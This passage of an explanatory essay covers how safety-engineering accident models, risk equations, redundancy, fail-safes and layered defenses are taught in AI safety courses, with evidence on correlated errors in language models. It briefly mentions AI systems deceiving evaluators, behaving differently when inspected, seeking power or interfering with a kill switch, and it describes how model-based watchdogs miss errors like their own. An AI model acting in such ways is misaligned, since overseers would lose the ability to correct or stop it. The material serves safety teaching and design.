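# Accident Models from Safety Engineering in AI Safety Textbooks

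## What accident models are and how they entered AI safety teaching

An accident model is a theory of how accidents happen. Safety engineers, who study how aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors fail and how to keep those failures from hurting people, have produced several models that disagree about where to look for causes. If a cook slips on a wet kitchen floor, an investigator who sees accidents as chains of broken parts will look for a leaking hose. An investigator who sees them as products of a whole organization will ask why the cook was running, who put off the repair, and how many people had stepped around the puddle that week. The first would probably recommend a new hose, and the second a change to the staffing.

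Since 2022, AI safety courses and textbooks have taught accident models to people who may later build or regulate AI systems. Much of that teaching originated with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. His textbook covers the models in the most detail.

### Hazards, threats, failure modes and barriers

The kitchen floor can carry the rest of the basic vocabulary, and Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, uses a slippery floor himself. A *hazard* is a source of danger that could cause harm, and here it is the wet patch. A hazard does not amount to a risk until somebody can come to harm from it. Hendrycks gives the example of a shark, which endangers nobody if nobody enters the water, and a wet patch in a locked kitchen is the same. (Nancy Leveson, whose accident model STAMP appears in most of these courses, uses "hazard" more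 narrowly, for a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss.)

A *failure mode* is a way in which a system can fail, such as the dishwasher hose splitting. Failure modes and hazards only partly overlap. A dishwasher that will not start has failed without endangering anyone, and a slippery, freshly mopped floor is a hazard even though nothing has failed. A *threat* is a hazard with malicious intent behind it, such as a dismissed employee who pours oil on the floor.

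A *barrier* is any measure that prevents an accident or limits its harm. Hendrycks mostly speaks of preventative measures, which make an accident less likely (a rubber mat, a warning sign), and protective measures, which reduce the harm if one occurs (a first-aid kit).

His examples of AI failure modes are pursuing the wrong goal, and pursuing a simplified goal efficiently while ignoring the side effects. His example of a hazard is a rapidly changing environment, in which a system may behave unpredictably because the conditions differ from those of its training. His example of a threat is someone who contaminates the training data so that the system later makes harmful decisions.

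### The two risk equations

To compare hazards, safety engineers multiply how likely an accident is by how bad it would be, and add up the results. Hendrycks calls this the classic risk equation:

$$\text{Risk} = \sum_{\text{hazard}} P(\text{hazard}) \times \text{severity}(\text{hazard})$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a fall on the wet patch in a given year is 0.2 and that a fall leads to ten lost days of work. The patch's risk is then 2 lost days a year. The deep fryer has a 0.05 chance of burning someone in a year, but a burn leads to thirty lost days, so its risk is 1.5 lost days a year. The kitchen's total risk is 3.5 lost days a year, and the fryer deserves nearly as much attention as the floor even though it hurts people a quarter as often.

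The textbook's longer version, the disaster risk equation, has four factors:

$$\text{Risk} = \sum_{h} P(h) \times \text{severity}(h) \times \text{exposure}(h) \times \text{vulnerability}(h)$$

*Exposure* measures how much people come into contact with the hazard, and *vulnerability* measures how easily it harms them once the accident happens. Suppose the staff cross the wet patch 2,000 times a year and slip once in 10,000 crossings, a fall costs an average adult ten days, and average adults have a vulnerability of 1. The risk is 2,000 × 0.0001 × 10 × 1, or 2 lost days again. The manager can now see several things to change. A mat that halves the chance of slipping cuts the risk to 1 day. Moving the plate rack so that people cross the patch only 500 times cuts it to half a day without a mat. Hiring older cooks with a vulnerability of 1.5 and changing nothing else raises it to 3 days.

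*P* means different things in the two equations. In the classic one, it is the chance of an accident (0.2 a year). In the longer one, it is the chance of an accident given that somebody is on the wet floor (1 in 10,000), and exposure is a separate factor. Using 0.2 in the longer equation would therefore count exposure twice.

Hendrycks does not intend the longer equation to be mathematically rigorous. It is meant to show that raising any factor raises the risk, lowering any factor lowers it, and bringing one factor to zero removes the risk from that hazard. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) gave an earlier version in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, where they wrote risk as hazard times exposure times vulnerability and added that the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". That seems the right way to read it, because nobody has a unit for vulnerability and the factors affect each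 other. For example, a cook who trusts the mat may walk faster.

Both works add a term for the *ability to cope*, the capacity to recover afterwards. The equation divides the other terms by it, so a restaurant next door to a good clinic has a lower risk than one far from any doctor. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply this term to AI, writing that if people lost control of a very capable system, the ability to cope might be zero, which would make the risk infinite.

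This is a fair way to say that some losses are permanent, but it is a poor way to set priorities. Once the divisor is zero, a catastrophe with a one-in-a-billion chance and one with a one-in-ten chance both come out infinite, so the equation can't rank them. In practice Hendrycks uses probability, suggesting that we aim for a chance of existential catastrophe below 0.01% per century. Because no real system reaches zero risk, he also advises researchers to talk about "reducing risk from AIs" instead of "solving the alignment problem" (alignment means making AI systems pursue what people want). *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the term "unitary model of AI safety" for the approach he is arguing against, which looks for one extremely dependable technique.

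### From the equation to AI research

The classic equation helps prevent hasty inferences. Showing that an AI system could seize control of critical infrastructure establishes a severe hazard, but not how likely the system is to try. Hendrycks concludes that evaluators have to assess both capabilities (what a system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do).

He also bases a research agenda on the factors. Robustness research, which makes AI systems hard to trick, lowers vulnerability. Monitoring, which includes detecting anomalies and hidden malicious functions, lowers exposure. Control research, such as work on reducing a system's drive to seek power, lowers the probability and severity of damage. His example is proxy gaming, in which an AI system learns to score well on an imperfect measure of what its designers wanted. Developers could flag the odd behavior early (exposure), limit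 the system's power so that its mistakes do less damage (hazard level), or improve the measure and depend less on the system (vulnerability).

The mapping is loose. In the example of the wet kitchen floor, vulnerability is a property of the person who falls, while in the research agenda it is a property of the AI system that might cause the harm. Monitoring also lowers exposure only if somebody acts on the alarm. The scheme is useful for checking that a safety plan has not left out a whole class of measures, but it does not measure how much each research area is worth.

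Both equations also add up the hazards separately. In the kitchen, the worst accident is probably a cook slipping on the wet patch and falling against the fryer. Neither the 2 days for falls nor the 1.5 days for burns includes that accident, so it counts toward the total only if someone lists it as a separate hazard. Accident models are theories about how such combinations arise, which is why the teaching texts cover them after the equations.

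### The teaching texts

Some of this borrowing is older than the courses. Hendrycks takes his account of high-reliability organizations, which run dangerous technology with very few serious accidents, from a 2017 article by Thomas Dietterich in *AI Magazine*. The June 2022 paper by Hendrycks and Mazeika already contains nearly all the vocabulary of the courses. They complained that the literature on existential risk from AI lacked a grounded discussion of risk and relied on "a form of inchoate hazard analysis". They offered instead definitions, the risk equation, a list of safe-design principles and a worksheet for researchers to analyze their own papers.

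Hendrycks and Mazeika also had a practical reason to care which accident model their readers held, because the model affects which research gets credit. If accidents are chains of events, a safety paper ought to show which link it breaks. They rejected that demand, arguing that safety emerges from a whole sociotechnical system (people, organizations and technology together), so work on safety culture, on monitoring tools or on making safety features cheaper can matter even if it fixes no particular failure.

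*Intro to ML Safety*, a course that Hendrycks created at the Center for AI Safety in 2022, has three lectures under the heading "Safety Engineering", which come before any lecture on making machine-learning models robust. The first covers risk decomposition, including the disaster risk equation and the ability to cope. The second covers accident models: the Swiss cheese model, the bow-tie model, STAMP, and failure modes and effects analysis (a method that lists the ways parts can fail and ranks them by severity, likelihood and how easily someone would notice). The third covers black swans, which are rare and extreme events that most people did not foresee.

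In 2023 Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Woodside published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, which has a section on organizational risks. The first chapter of the textbook has the same subject as the paper and nearly the same title. It divides the risks into malicious use, AI races, organizational risks and rogue AIs. The section on organizational risks explains why accidents are hard to avoid and how organizations can make catastrophe less likely.

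The textbook appeared online in 2024, and the print edition is dated 2025. When the Center for AI Safety launched the book, it also announced a free online course for July to October 2024 (Center for AI Safety, 2024, *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*). The course was planned as nine weeks of small-group discussion, at about five hours a week, followed by a four-week project. It required no technical background, so the accident models now reach policy and law students as well as programmers.

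Chapter 4, "Safety Engineering", is the most important part for accident models and runs for about sixty pages. Hendrycks covers the risk equations, then a measure of reliability and eight safe-design principles. He then presents the Swiss cheese model, the bow-tie model and fault tree analysis, which works backward from a bad outcome to its possible causes, and spends several pages on their limitations. Next he covers theories that look at the whole system, including normal accident theory, high-reliability organizations, STAMP and drift into failure, and he ends with rare events and black swans. The organizational theories get far more space than in the 2022 lecture.

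One person contributed to all of these texts, so their agreement is weak evidence that the models suit AI. A better check is a course with a different origin, such as Carnegie Mellon University's *Machine Learning in Production*, which teaches students to build products that contain machine-learning components. Its spring 2025 site includes a lecture on safety. The instructors mention existential risk early on and set it aside as "not a real concern" for the kind of products they teach students to build. They focus on hazard analysis, industry standards, and assurance cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system meets a safety requirement.

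The Carnegie Mellon instructors still agree with Hendrycks on the central point. They teach that safety is a property of a system in its surroundings, and that software is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. They also distinguish safety from reliability. Engineers can build a safe system out of unreliable parts by adding safeguards, and a stronger gas tank may do more damage when it fails. In one of their examples, a delivery robot trapped a wheelchair user on a Pittsburgh street in 2019, days after the robots began to operate independently. A test of how accurately the robot recognized obstacles might well have missed that danger. Both groups teach that component tests do not establish safety. Because they disagree about how dangerous AI could become, their agreement on this counts for more than the repetition of the idea across Hendrycks's own texts.

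Writing for policymakers now uses the same vocabulary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) recommends defense in depth, the use of several barriers so that one failure does not cause an accident, and calls it the Swiss cheese model.

### The case for borrowing, and a warning

Hendrycks writes in his preface that most people think about AI risk through conceptual models they have never spelled out, and that those models shape what they do about it. His book teaches theories from other industries because it aims to "replace these implicit models with explicit, time-tested models." In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika had made the bolder claim that these concepts had enabled dozens of industries to run complex, high-risk systems "without catastrophes".

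The first half of this argument is convincing. Someone who insists on finding the one faulty component is using an accident model, even if they don't know its name, and a named model is easier to criticize. "Time-tested" is harder to accept, because long use shows that engineers find a concept helpful, not that it prevents accidents. Hendrycks reports in chapter 4 that safety engineers largely regard the Swiss cheese, bow-tie and fault-tree approaches as "overly simplistic and outdated". He also teaches normal accident theory, according to which serious accidents are inevitable in some kinds of system however good the management. That is hard to reconcile with a record free of catastrophes.

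He also warns against borrowing too much. Chapter 4 opens by noting that it is tempting to compare AI to other dangerous technologies, from airplanes to nuclear weapons, and copy their safety measures. He argues that each technology has its own uses and risks, so a copied protocol may mislead, or leave gaps where the parallel fails. He repeats the warning before introducing theories of whole systems: "We should not anchor to individual safety approaches used in rockets or power plants." The Carnegie Mellon instructors give a concrete reason for such caution. They note that most existing safety certification standards were not written with machine learning in mind, and that even where the standards fit, their effectiveness is unclear.

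Hendrycks treats AI safety as a special case of safety engineering and wants to adopt the field's general theory. On the book's website, Hendrycks (2024) describes the chapter as drawing general lessons from airplanes and nuclear power plants. That is consistent with the warning, provided that the lessons really are general. But researchers arrived at them by studying those same industries, so the theory still depends on those cases even without their protocols. The theory of high-reliability organizations, for instance, is based on studies of air traffic control, aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants.

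The definitions in chapter 4 suggest one case where accident models might not apply as generally. Hendrycks's examples of threats are all human: a hacker, a hostile nation, and somebody who tampers with training data. But the previous chapter describes AI systems that could learn to deceive their evaluators and might cooperate only until they were powerful enough to stop. By his definition, such a system comes close to being a threat, and it is also what the engineers are trying to make safe. Aircraft designers have to plan for hijackers, but they have never had to plan for a wing that behaves differently when inspected.

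## Safe-design principles: redundancy, fail-safes and separation of duties

Before he introduces any accident model, Hendrycks lists eight design principles: redundancy, separation of duties, least privilege, fail-safes, antifragility, negative feedback, transparency and defense in depth. He wants engineers to build these in from the start, because patching a system after each problem tends to work less well. The principles apply to the computers and people around an AI system as well as to the system itself. He acknowledges that some may be useless or counterproductive in some systems.

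Each of these principles depends on a condition. For example, a spare tire gets a driver home if one tire bursts, but not if a strip of nails bursts all four. Car engineers can usually find out whether such a condition holds. This is harder for AI systems, although researchers have now measured one condition, the independence of backups, fairly well.

### Redundancy and the moral parliament

Redundancy means having several components that can each do a critical job, so that one failure is not enough to cause an accident. In Hendrycks's example, a car's handbrake can still slow it down when the foot brake fails. The benefit depends on the brakes failing independently, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other fails. If a flood soaks both brakes, they will probably fail together, and the second brake adds little.

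His AI example is a "moral parliament". An AI system facing a moral decision would simulate delegates for several moral theories or groups of people, let them negotiate and vote, and follow the result. Every theory gives strange advice in some extreme cases, and he hopes the other delegates would outvote it in those cases.

This works if the delegates make mistakes in different cases. A theory that counts only consequences and a theory that always forbids lying probably do. But if one language model simulates all the delegates, any mistake it makes about the facts will affect every vote.

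### The Knight-Leveson experiment

Software engineers met this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If the programs fail independently, the chance that a majority fails shrinks exponentially as engineers add versions, so they could hope to get very high reliability from ordinary programs.

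Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. (Leveson later developed STAMP.) Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote their own version of a program that had to read simulated radar data, check 15 mostly geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students could consult books but could not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference program they trusted.

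The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 passed more than 99.9% of the tests. To find out whether they failed independently, Knight and Leveson used the separate failure rates to calculate the chance that no program fails on a given test ($P_0$) and the chance that exactly one does ($P_1$). What remains is the chance that two or more fail together. They compared that prediction with $K$, the number of joint failures they observed in $n$ tests:

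$$P_{\text{more}} = 1 - P_0 - P_1, \qquad z = \frac{K - nP_{\text{more}}}{\sqrt{nP_{\text{more}}(1-P_{\text{more}})}}$$

If the programs had failed independently at these rates, some of them would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. This happened on 1,255 tests, about ten times as many. The *z* value was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

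The students made the same mistakes separately. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact mathematics but fails in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and all the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analyzed so far involved programs from both universities. The most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with the others. In the questionnaires, the students largely agreed about which parts of the problem were hard.

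The experiment covered one small problem, with programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson said that the result might not extend to other software. They concluded that N-version programming may provide less reliability than the theory predicts, not that it was useless, and that designers of life-critical systems should hold off on using it until there was more evidence. Some of the method's proponents attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misstating what Knight and Leveson had done.

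In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that, for systems that must almost never fail, experiments cannot justify the assumption that redundant software versions fail independently. They also thought the arguments for simply assuming independence were too weak.

### Do language models fail independently?

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. It kept the specification, the 200-test entry exam and the million random tests, and varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. Of the 69 programs attempted, 48 passed the exam. Two or more of these failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

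Again the programs shared a few specific mistakes. The most common was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many of the faulty programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger. If the points lie almost in a line, for example, the circle through them is very large, while the smallest circle containing them is only as wide as the distance between the outer two. Programs from different agents and in all three languages contained this error.

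Voting still helped by removing mistakes that only one program made, though it kept those that many shared. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer, average failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per group. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been about 173. No group of three failed more than 419 times, which is also the number of tests on which at least two programs failed together within each of the three languages.

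Language models also make correlated errors outside programming. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard of 71 models, the rate was 60%, compared with a third if they picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, it was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

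Comparing models with random picking may overstate how much their errors are linked, because some wrong answers are tempting enough that even models with nothing in common would choose them together. Tieman and Markou (2026) corrected for this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They estimated how strongly each question attracts a particular wrong answer, using the other models in their set of 38. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 is the maximum, the pairs of models with the most similar writing patterns scored 0.167 on average, and the most different pairs scored 0.086. So diversity roughly halves the excess agreement but does not remove it.

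For a backup system, though, the uncorrected numbers matter. If the main system and its backup both choose the same tempting wrong answer, the accident happens whatever the reason. Knight and Leveson made this point about their programs in 1986, which is why they counted joint failures without first asking what caused them.

It is less clear whether better models make better backups. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more on their errors, even when different companies make them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this trend, since two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer to a mislabeled question. By contrast, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence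 in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found that the stronger of its twelve models had more distinctive failures than the weak ones. The study tested programs by running them, which makes a bad answer key less likely, but most of its models were small or already old.

Nogueira and colleagues also compared the reliability gained from majority voting with the improvement possible with independent failures. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of that possible improvement, raising reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, but only 24% when one model wrote all five. Results were worse on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, where the programs' failures overlapped more than on ordinary inputs. This is a safety concern because backups are most needed on unusual inputs.

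Programs written under different prompts, including one that asked for unconventional programs, overlapped in their failures about as much as programs written under the same prompt. This suggests that a moral parliament should use several models, because delegates played by one model would differ mainly in their instructions. However, coding problems are not moral dilemmas, and delegates' instructions would differ more than these prompts did.

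Majority voting is not always the best way to combine redundant models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. Adding the other 14 to the best model as voting backups would therefore have made the system less accurate. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. Weak models probably account for some of the vote's lower score.

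### Separation of duties and least privilege

Redundancy means giving several components the same job, while separation of duties means dividing a job so that nobody can misuse the whole system alone. Hendrycks illustrates separation of duties with a laboratory that stores two chemicals that explode when mixed in large amounts. The lab keeps them in separate cupboards, and a different person hands out each one in small quantities. He applies this to AI by proposing many narrow models, each specialized for one task, instead of one general model. He connects this with "comprehensive AI services", a view of AI as a collection of products that provide services.

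Separation of duties works if the parties neither collude nor share a flaw. In a laboratory with separated duties, a thief has to recruit a colleague, who might report him. Suppose a company pays its suppliers through three AI agents, one to check invoices, one to approve them and one to send the money. If all three are copies of one model, a forged invoice that fools the first will probably fool the second. If the model has acquired a hidden goal in training, every copy has it, and the copies may act together without exchanging a message.

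Experiments with model judges show that checking is weaker when the judge makes the same mistakes as the model it grades. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the standard for grading others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Goel and colleagues asked models to grade written answers without seeing the solutions. A large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, though the two had scored 41% and 51% on the multiple-choice version. Across nine judges, models similar to the judge got higher marks even after controlling for accuracy.

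Narrow models would help less if developers made them all by specializing one general model. On the larger of the two leaderboards, Kim and colleagues found that two models with the same base architecture agreed on wrong answers about 8 percentage points more often.

Separation of duties still gives some protection when copies of one model fill every role. The approving agent can check different evidence from the first agent, such as delivery records, which a forged invoice does not change. The copies also have separate permissions, so the agent that checks invoices cannot send money if the bank's software rejects its instructions, however badly it judges the invoice.

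Under the principle of least privilege, each agent has only the access it needs for its task, as when a laboratory keeps a cupboard locked. Hendrycks suggests that we might avoid connecting AI systems to the internet or giving them administrator access to confidential information, partly because some of them might seek power. Of his principles, this one seems the most resistant to shared errors, because access limits don't depend on anyone's judgment, provided that ordinary software outside the model enforces them.

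Least privilege works only if somebody can say in advance what the task requires. That is easy for an agent that reads invoices. But an agent told to run the whole office needs the calendar, the email and the bank account, so the least privilege for the task is nearly full privilege. Coding agents like those in the experiment by Ron and colleagues need tools to work, so the designer has to decide which tools to allow and for how long. Security engineers usually start from no access and add permissions one by one, because if they forget one, the agent is refused access and somebody notices. If they start from a list of forbidden actions and forget one, perhaps nobody will notice until the agent takes it.

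### Fail-safes and the missing safe state

A fail-safe keeps a system from doing harm when the system fails. Hendrycks gives the example of an elevator, where tension in the cables holds the brakes open. If the cables break, the brakes clamp onto the rails and hold the cabin in place. The loss of tension applies the brakes, so no sensor has to detect the failure and no operator has to react.

This works because a stationary elevator is safe and its passengers can wait. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway control system that uses the same idea. Two separately written programs control the signals, and if their results differ, the signals turn red. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its designers need a safe way to continue. On the Airbus A310, two programs control the slats and flaps, and if they disagree for long enough, the system disconnects and backup procedures allow the plane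 to fly on and land.

Whether a state is safe depends on the circumstances. In MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture slides *Traditional Hazard Analysis*, an aircraft engine that won't start on the ground is unreliable but safe, while one that fails in flight is unsafe. Thrust reversers redirect an engine's thrust to slow a plane after touchdown, and keeping them closed is safe in the air but dangerous on a wet runway. In 1991 a reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and the plane broke up, killing all 223 people aboard. On a plane landing at Warsaw, the reversers stayed shut when they were needed. The aircraft's logic allowed them to open only when there was enough weight on both main landing gears and the wheels were spinning fast enough, but the plane touched down on one wheel in a crosswind and the wheels slid on the water. The pilots could not override the system.

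Hendrycks proposes several fail-safes for AI. One would track the system's confidence in its own decisions and stop it from acting when confidence falls too low. Another would stop it when the estimated chance of harm gets too high. A kill switch would shut off every instance of a malfunctioning system.

Unlike an elevator brake, a confidence threshold depends on the system that may be failing, so a model that is confidently wrong will carry on. A better design, based on the Swedish railway's, is to run two models and stop when they disagree. This would catch every case in which only one model is wrong, but not those in which both give the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time.

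Stopping also has to be safe. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database, deleting each old record after it copies it. If someone stops it halfway, each database holds half of the customers and neither one works. The agent stopped when told to, but the company may be worse off than if it had let the agent finish. Engineers can avoid this by having the agent copy everything, check the copies and delete the old records only at the end. The company can then stop it at almost any point and go back to the old database. Some actions, such as sending an email or a payment, can't be arranged this way, so the safest time to stop is before the action. That is an argument for asking a person to approve them.

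The same question applies on a larger scale to the kill switch, which shuts off every instance of a model. Shutting them all off is harmless while people use the model for amusement, but if hospitals and power companies come to depend on it, doing so will be more like stopping an engine in flight. The hospitals and companies would need backup procedures like the A310's and enough staff who still know how to use them.

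A kill switch also requires someone to control every running copy of the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone who has downloaded them can run a copy on their own machines, even if the developer later removes the download page. The developer cannot return those copies to a safe state, so any safeguard of this kind has to come before the release. The textbook's kill switch therefore suits models that a company runs on its own servers, provided the model cannot copy itself elsewhere or interfere with the switch.

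### Antifragility, feedback, transparency and depth

An antifragile system gets stronger from adversity. Bones become denser with exercise, and a team that examines its failures may have fewer of them. For AI, Hendrycks says this would mean letting a system keep learning after release so that it could avoid repeating a bad decision.

He gives Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a reason for caution. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016 and designed it to improve by talking with people there. It soon began to post racist and sexist remarks, some of them apparently its own inventions, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. Tay adapted to its environment, but adversity makes a system safer only if the system can tell a correction from an attack, and Tay had no reliable way to do that. The organization could instead do the learning by studying failures and testing each change before release,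 which is slower but prevents strangers from training the system.

Negative feedback counteracts a change before it grows, as sweating does when the body gets too hot. Hendrycks suggests AI "watch dogs" that detect when a system is becoming too powerful or behaving dangerously. The system could then be disconnected from the internet, restored to an earlier version, or disempowered by other AI systems trained to do so. The watchdog has to detect the problem in time, and restoring an earlier version helps only if that version was safe. If the watchdog is itself a language model, the findings of Goel and colleagues also apply, since it may miss problems in behavior that resembles its own.

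Transparency means that operators know enough about a system to use it safely. Pilots need to know how to switch the autopilot on, how to override it, and how to avoid doing either by accident. In AI, this principle supports research into how models reach their decisions, which might reveal deception before it does damage. But transparency is of little use if operators can't act on what they know. The pilots at Warsaw would have had no way to open the reversers even if they had fully understood the reverser logic.

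The last principle, defense in depth, combines the others, on the assumption that any single one will sometimes fail. Hendrycks compares it to wearing a mask, keeping one's distance and washing one's hands during an epidemic. Like redundancy, it depends on the layers failing independently, and the layers can also interfere with one another. For example, avoiding all company reduces infections but may weaken the immune system, which is another defense. Adding layers also makes a system more complex, which can create new ways for it to fail.

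He wants the layers to include protective measures as well as preventative ones, and uses the Titanic as an example. Its watertight compartments were supposed to keep it afloat, and many people thought it unsinkable. The lifeboats could not hold everyone aboard, partly because the planners expected them to ferry passengers to a rescue ship in several trips while the Titanic stayed afloat.

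## The Swiss cheese model and the arithmetic of layered defenses

The Swiss cheese model, the most familiar picture of defense in depth, comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester. In the early 1970s he was making tea and feeding his cat when he spooned cat food into the teapot. He noticed that the mistake was not random, since the two jobs were similar and he was doing both at once, and he began to record such slips. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how his interest moved from these slips to industrial accidents. In 1987 Reason was struggling to write a book about error when John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, drew a row of overlapping planes on a napkin in a pub. The planes stood for the parts of an organization, with its defenses at the end, and Reason added the holes. Rob Lee, who headed Australia's air safety investigators, later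 suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese, and Reason used it in 2000 to explain the idea to doctors.

### Slices, holes and the conditions behind them

*Human error* (Reason, 2000) contrasts two ways of explaining a mistake. The "person approach" blames the nurse who forgot, and leads to posters, retraining and discipline. Reason grants that blaming people is satisfying and legally convenient, but the same circumstances tend to provoke the same errors whoever is on duty. The "system approach" assumes that people err and asks why the defenses failed.

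Those defenses are the slices. They include engineered defenses such as alarms and automatic shutdowns, people such as pilots and surgeons, and procedures. Each slice has holes that, unlike those in real cheese, keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through. AHRQ's *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US government's healthcare-quality agency, gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. The slices there include a convention for marking left and right on scans, a rule that the surgeon signs the correct spot when first meeting the patient, and a second check in the operating room.

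Reason attributes the holes to *active failures* and *latent conditions*. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the system, and their effects are usually short-lived. At Chernobyl, the operators switched off one safety system after another. Latent conditions come from decisions by designers, managers and the people who write procedures, and they can lie dormant for years. They can provoke errors, as understaffing does, or weaken the defenses directly, as when a plant has an alarm that nobody trusts. Because the decision behind a latent condition may have been sensible, Reason stopped calling these conditions "latent errors" on Wreathall's advice.

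Suppose a hospital shortens the gap between operations to treat more patients. A hurried surgeon forgets to sign the surgical site, and a hurried nurse ticks the checklist without reading it. The shorter gap made both errors more likely, but an investigator who looked only at these active failures would find two careless people and would probably call it bad luck that they worked the same shift. Reason compares active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one by one while more keep coming, and latent conditions to the swamps where they breed. He prefers to drain the swamps, partly because managers can find latent conditions before an accident, whereas the exact form of the next slip is hard to foresee.

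An accident can happen without a slip. After studying disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, Reason added to his model a path that runs straight from management decisions to the defenses. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, makes the same point about Challenger and Columbia, where the crews did nothing unsafe and the causes lay in decisions managers made before launch.

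### What the textbook keeps

Hendrycks keeps the slices, the holes and the idea that an accident needs a path through all of them. He concludes that designers can add slices or shrink the holes, and illustrates this with his earlier epidemic example. When a person with a weak immune system and a badly fitting mask walks into a shopping mall, there is a path through several defenses.

The textbook leaves out the distinction between active failures and latent conditions, which explains where the holes come from. In Reason's early versions, only the last plane stood for the defenses. The others stood for senior decision-makers, line managers, working conditions and the work itself. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues, who write about healthcare, still describe the theory as four levels that run from unsafe acts up to the influence of the organization. The textbook's diagram instead shows safety culture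 as one slice next to red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. On Reason's account, a careless culture would probably make holes in the red teaming too.

This omission affects the textbook's later criticism of the model. Hendrycks objects that the Swiss cheese model and similar models explain accidents by a faulty component or a human error and neglect the conditions behind it. His example is an event planner whose guests keep spilling their drinks. Asking the clumsy guests to be more careful will do little, but hiring a larger room or inviting fewer people will help. Reason gives the same advice in his analogy of mosquitoes and swamps, so the objection applies better to the simplified model than to the original.

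The textbook also adds something that Reason's article does not contain, which is a number for each layer.

### Nines of reliability

If a system gets a decision right with probability *p*, its *nines of reliability* are

$$k = -\log_{10}(1-p)$$

A system that is right 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two nines, 99.9% is three, and 50% is 0.3. If a system has *k* nines and is right with probability *p*, the average number of decisions up to and including its first mistake is 1/(1 − *p*), or 10 to the power *k*, so each extra nine multiplies it by ten. Raising reliability from 50% to 75% only doubles that number, while the seemingly smaller step from 99% to 99.9% increases it tenfold.

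Since the figure is an average, three nines of reliability do not guarantee 999 safe decisions before the first mistake. The chance of at least one mistake in the first 1,000 decisions is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Even with four nines of reliability, an AI model that handles a million requests a day makes about a hundred mistakes a day.

Hendrycks points out that nines measure probability but not severity. A game-playing program and a self-driving car may both have three nines, but the car's mistakes are far more dangerous. He adds that when a single failure would destroy civilization, one more nine makes civilization's expected lifespan ten times longer.

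The measure suits layered defenses because probabilities multiply and logarithms add. If the layers fail independently, their nines simply add up.

### Three layers, with and without a shared hole

Hendrycks writes that in many cases it seems reasonable to assume that a new layer removes 90% of the remaining risk, which is one extra nine per layer. He gives three AI examples with illustrative percentages. He supposes that adversarial fine-tuning, extra training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, stops 90% of them. He also supposes that an "artificial conscience", which restrains a system from pursuing its objective at the expense of human wellbeing, fails 10% of the time, and that a set of AI watchdogs catches nine out of ten cases of bad behavior.

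If the three layers fail independently, the share of cases that gets through all of them is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which is 99.9% reliability ("three nines").

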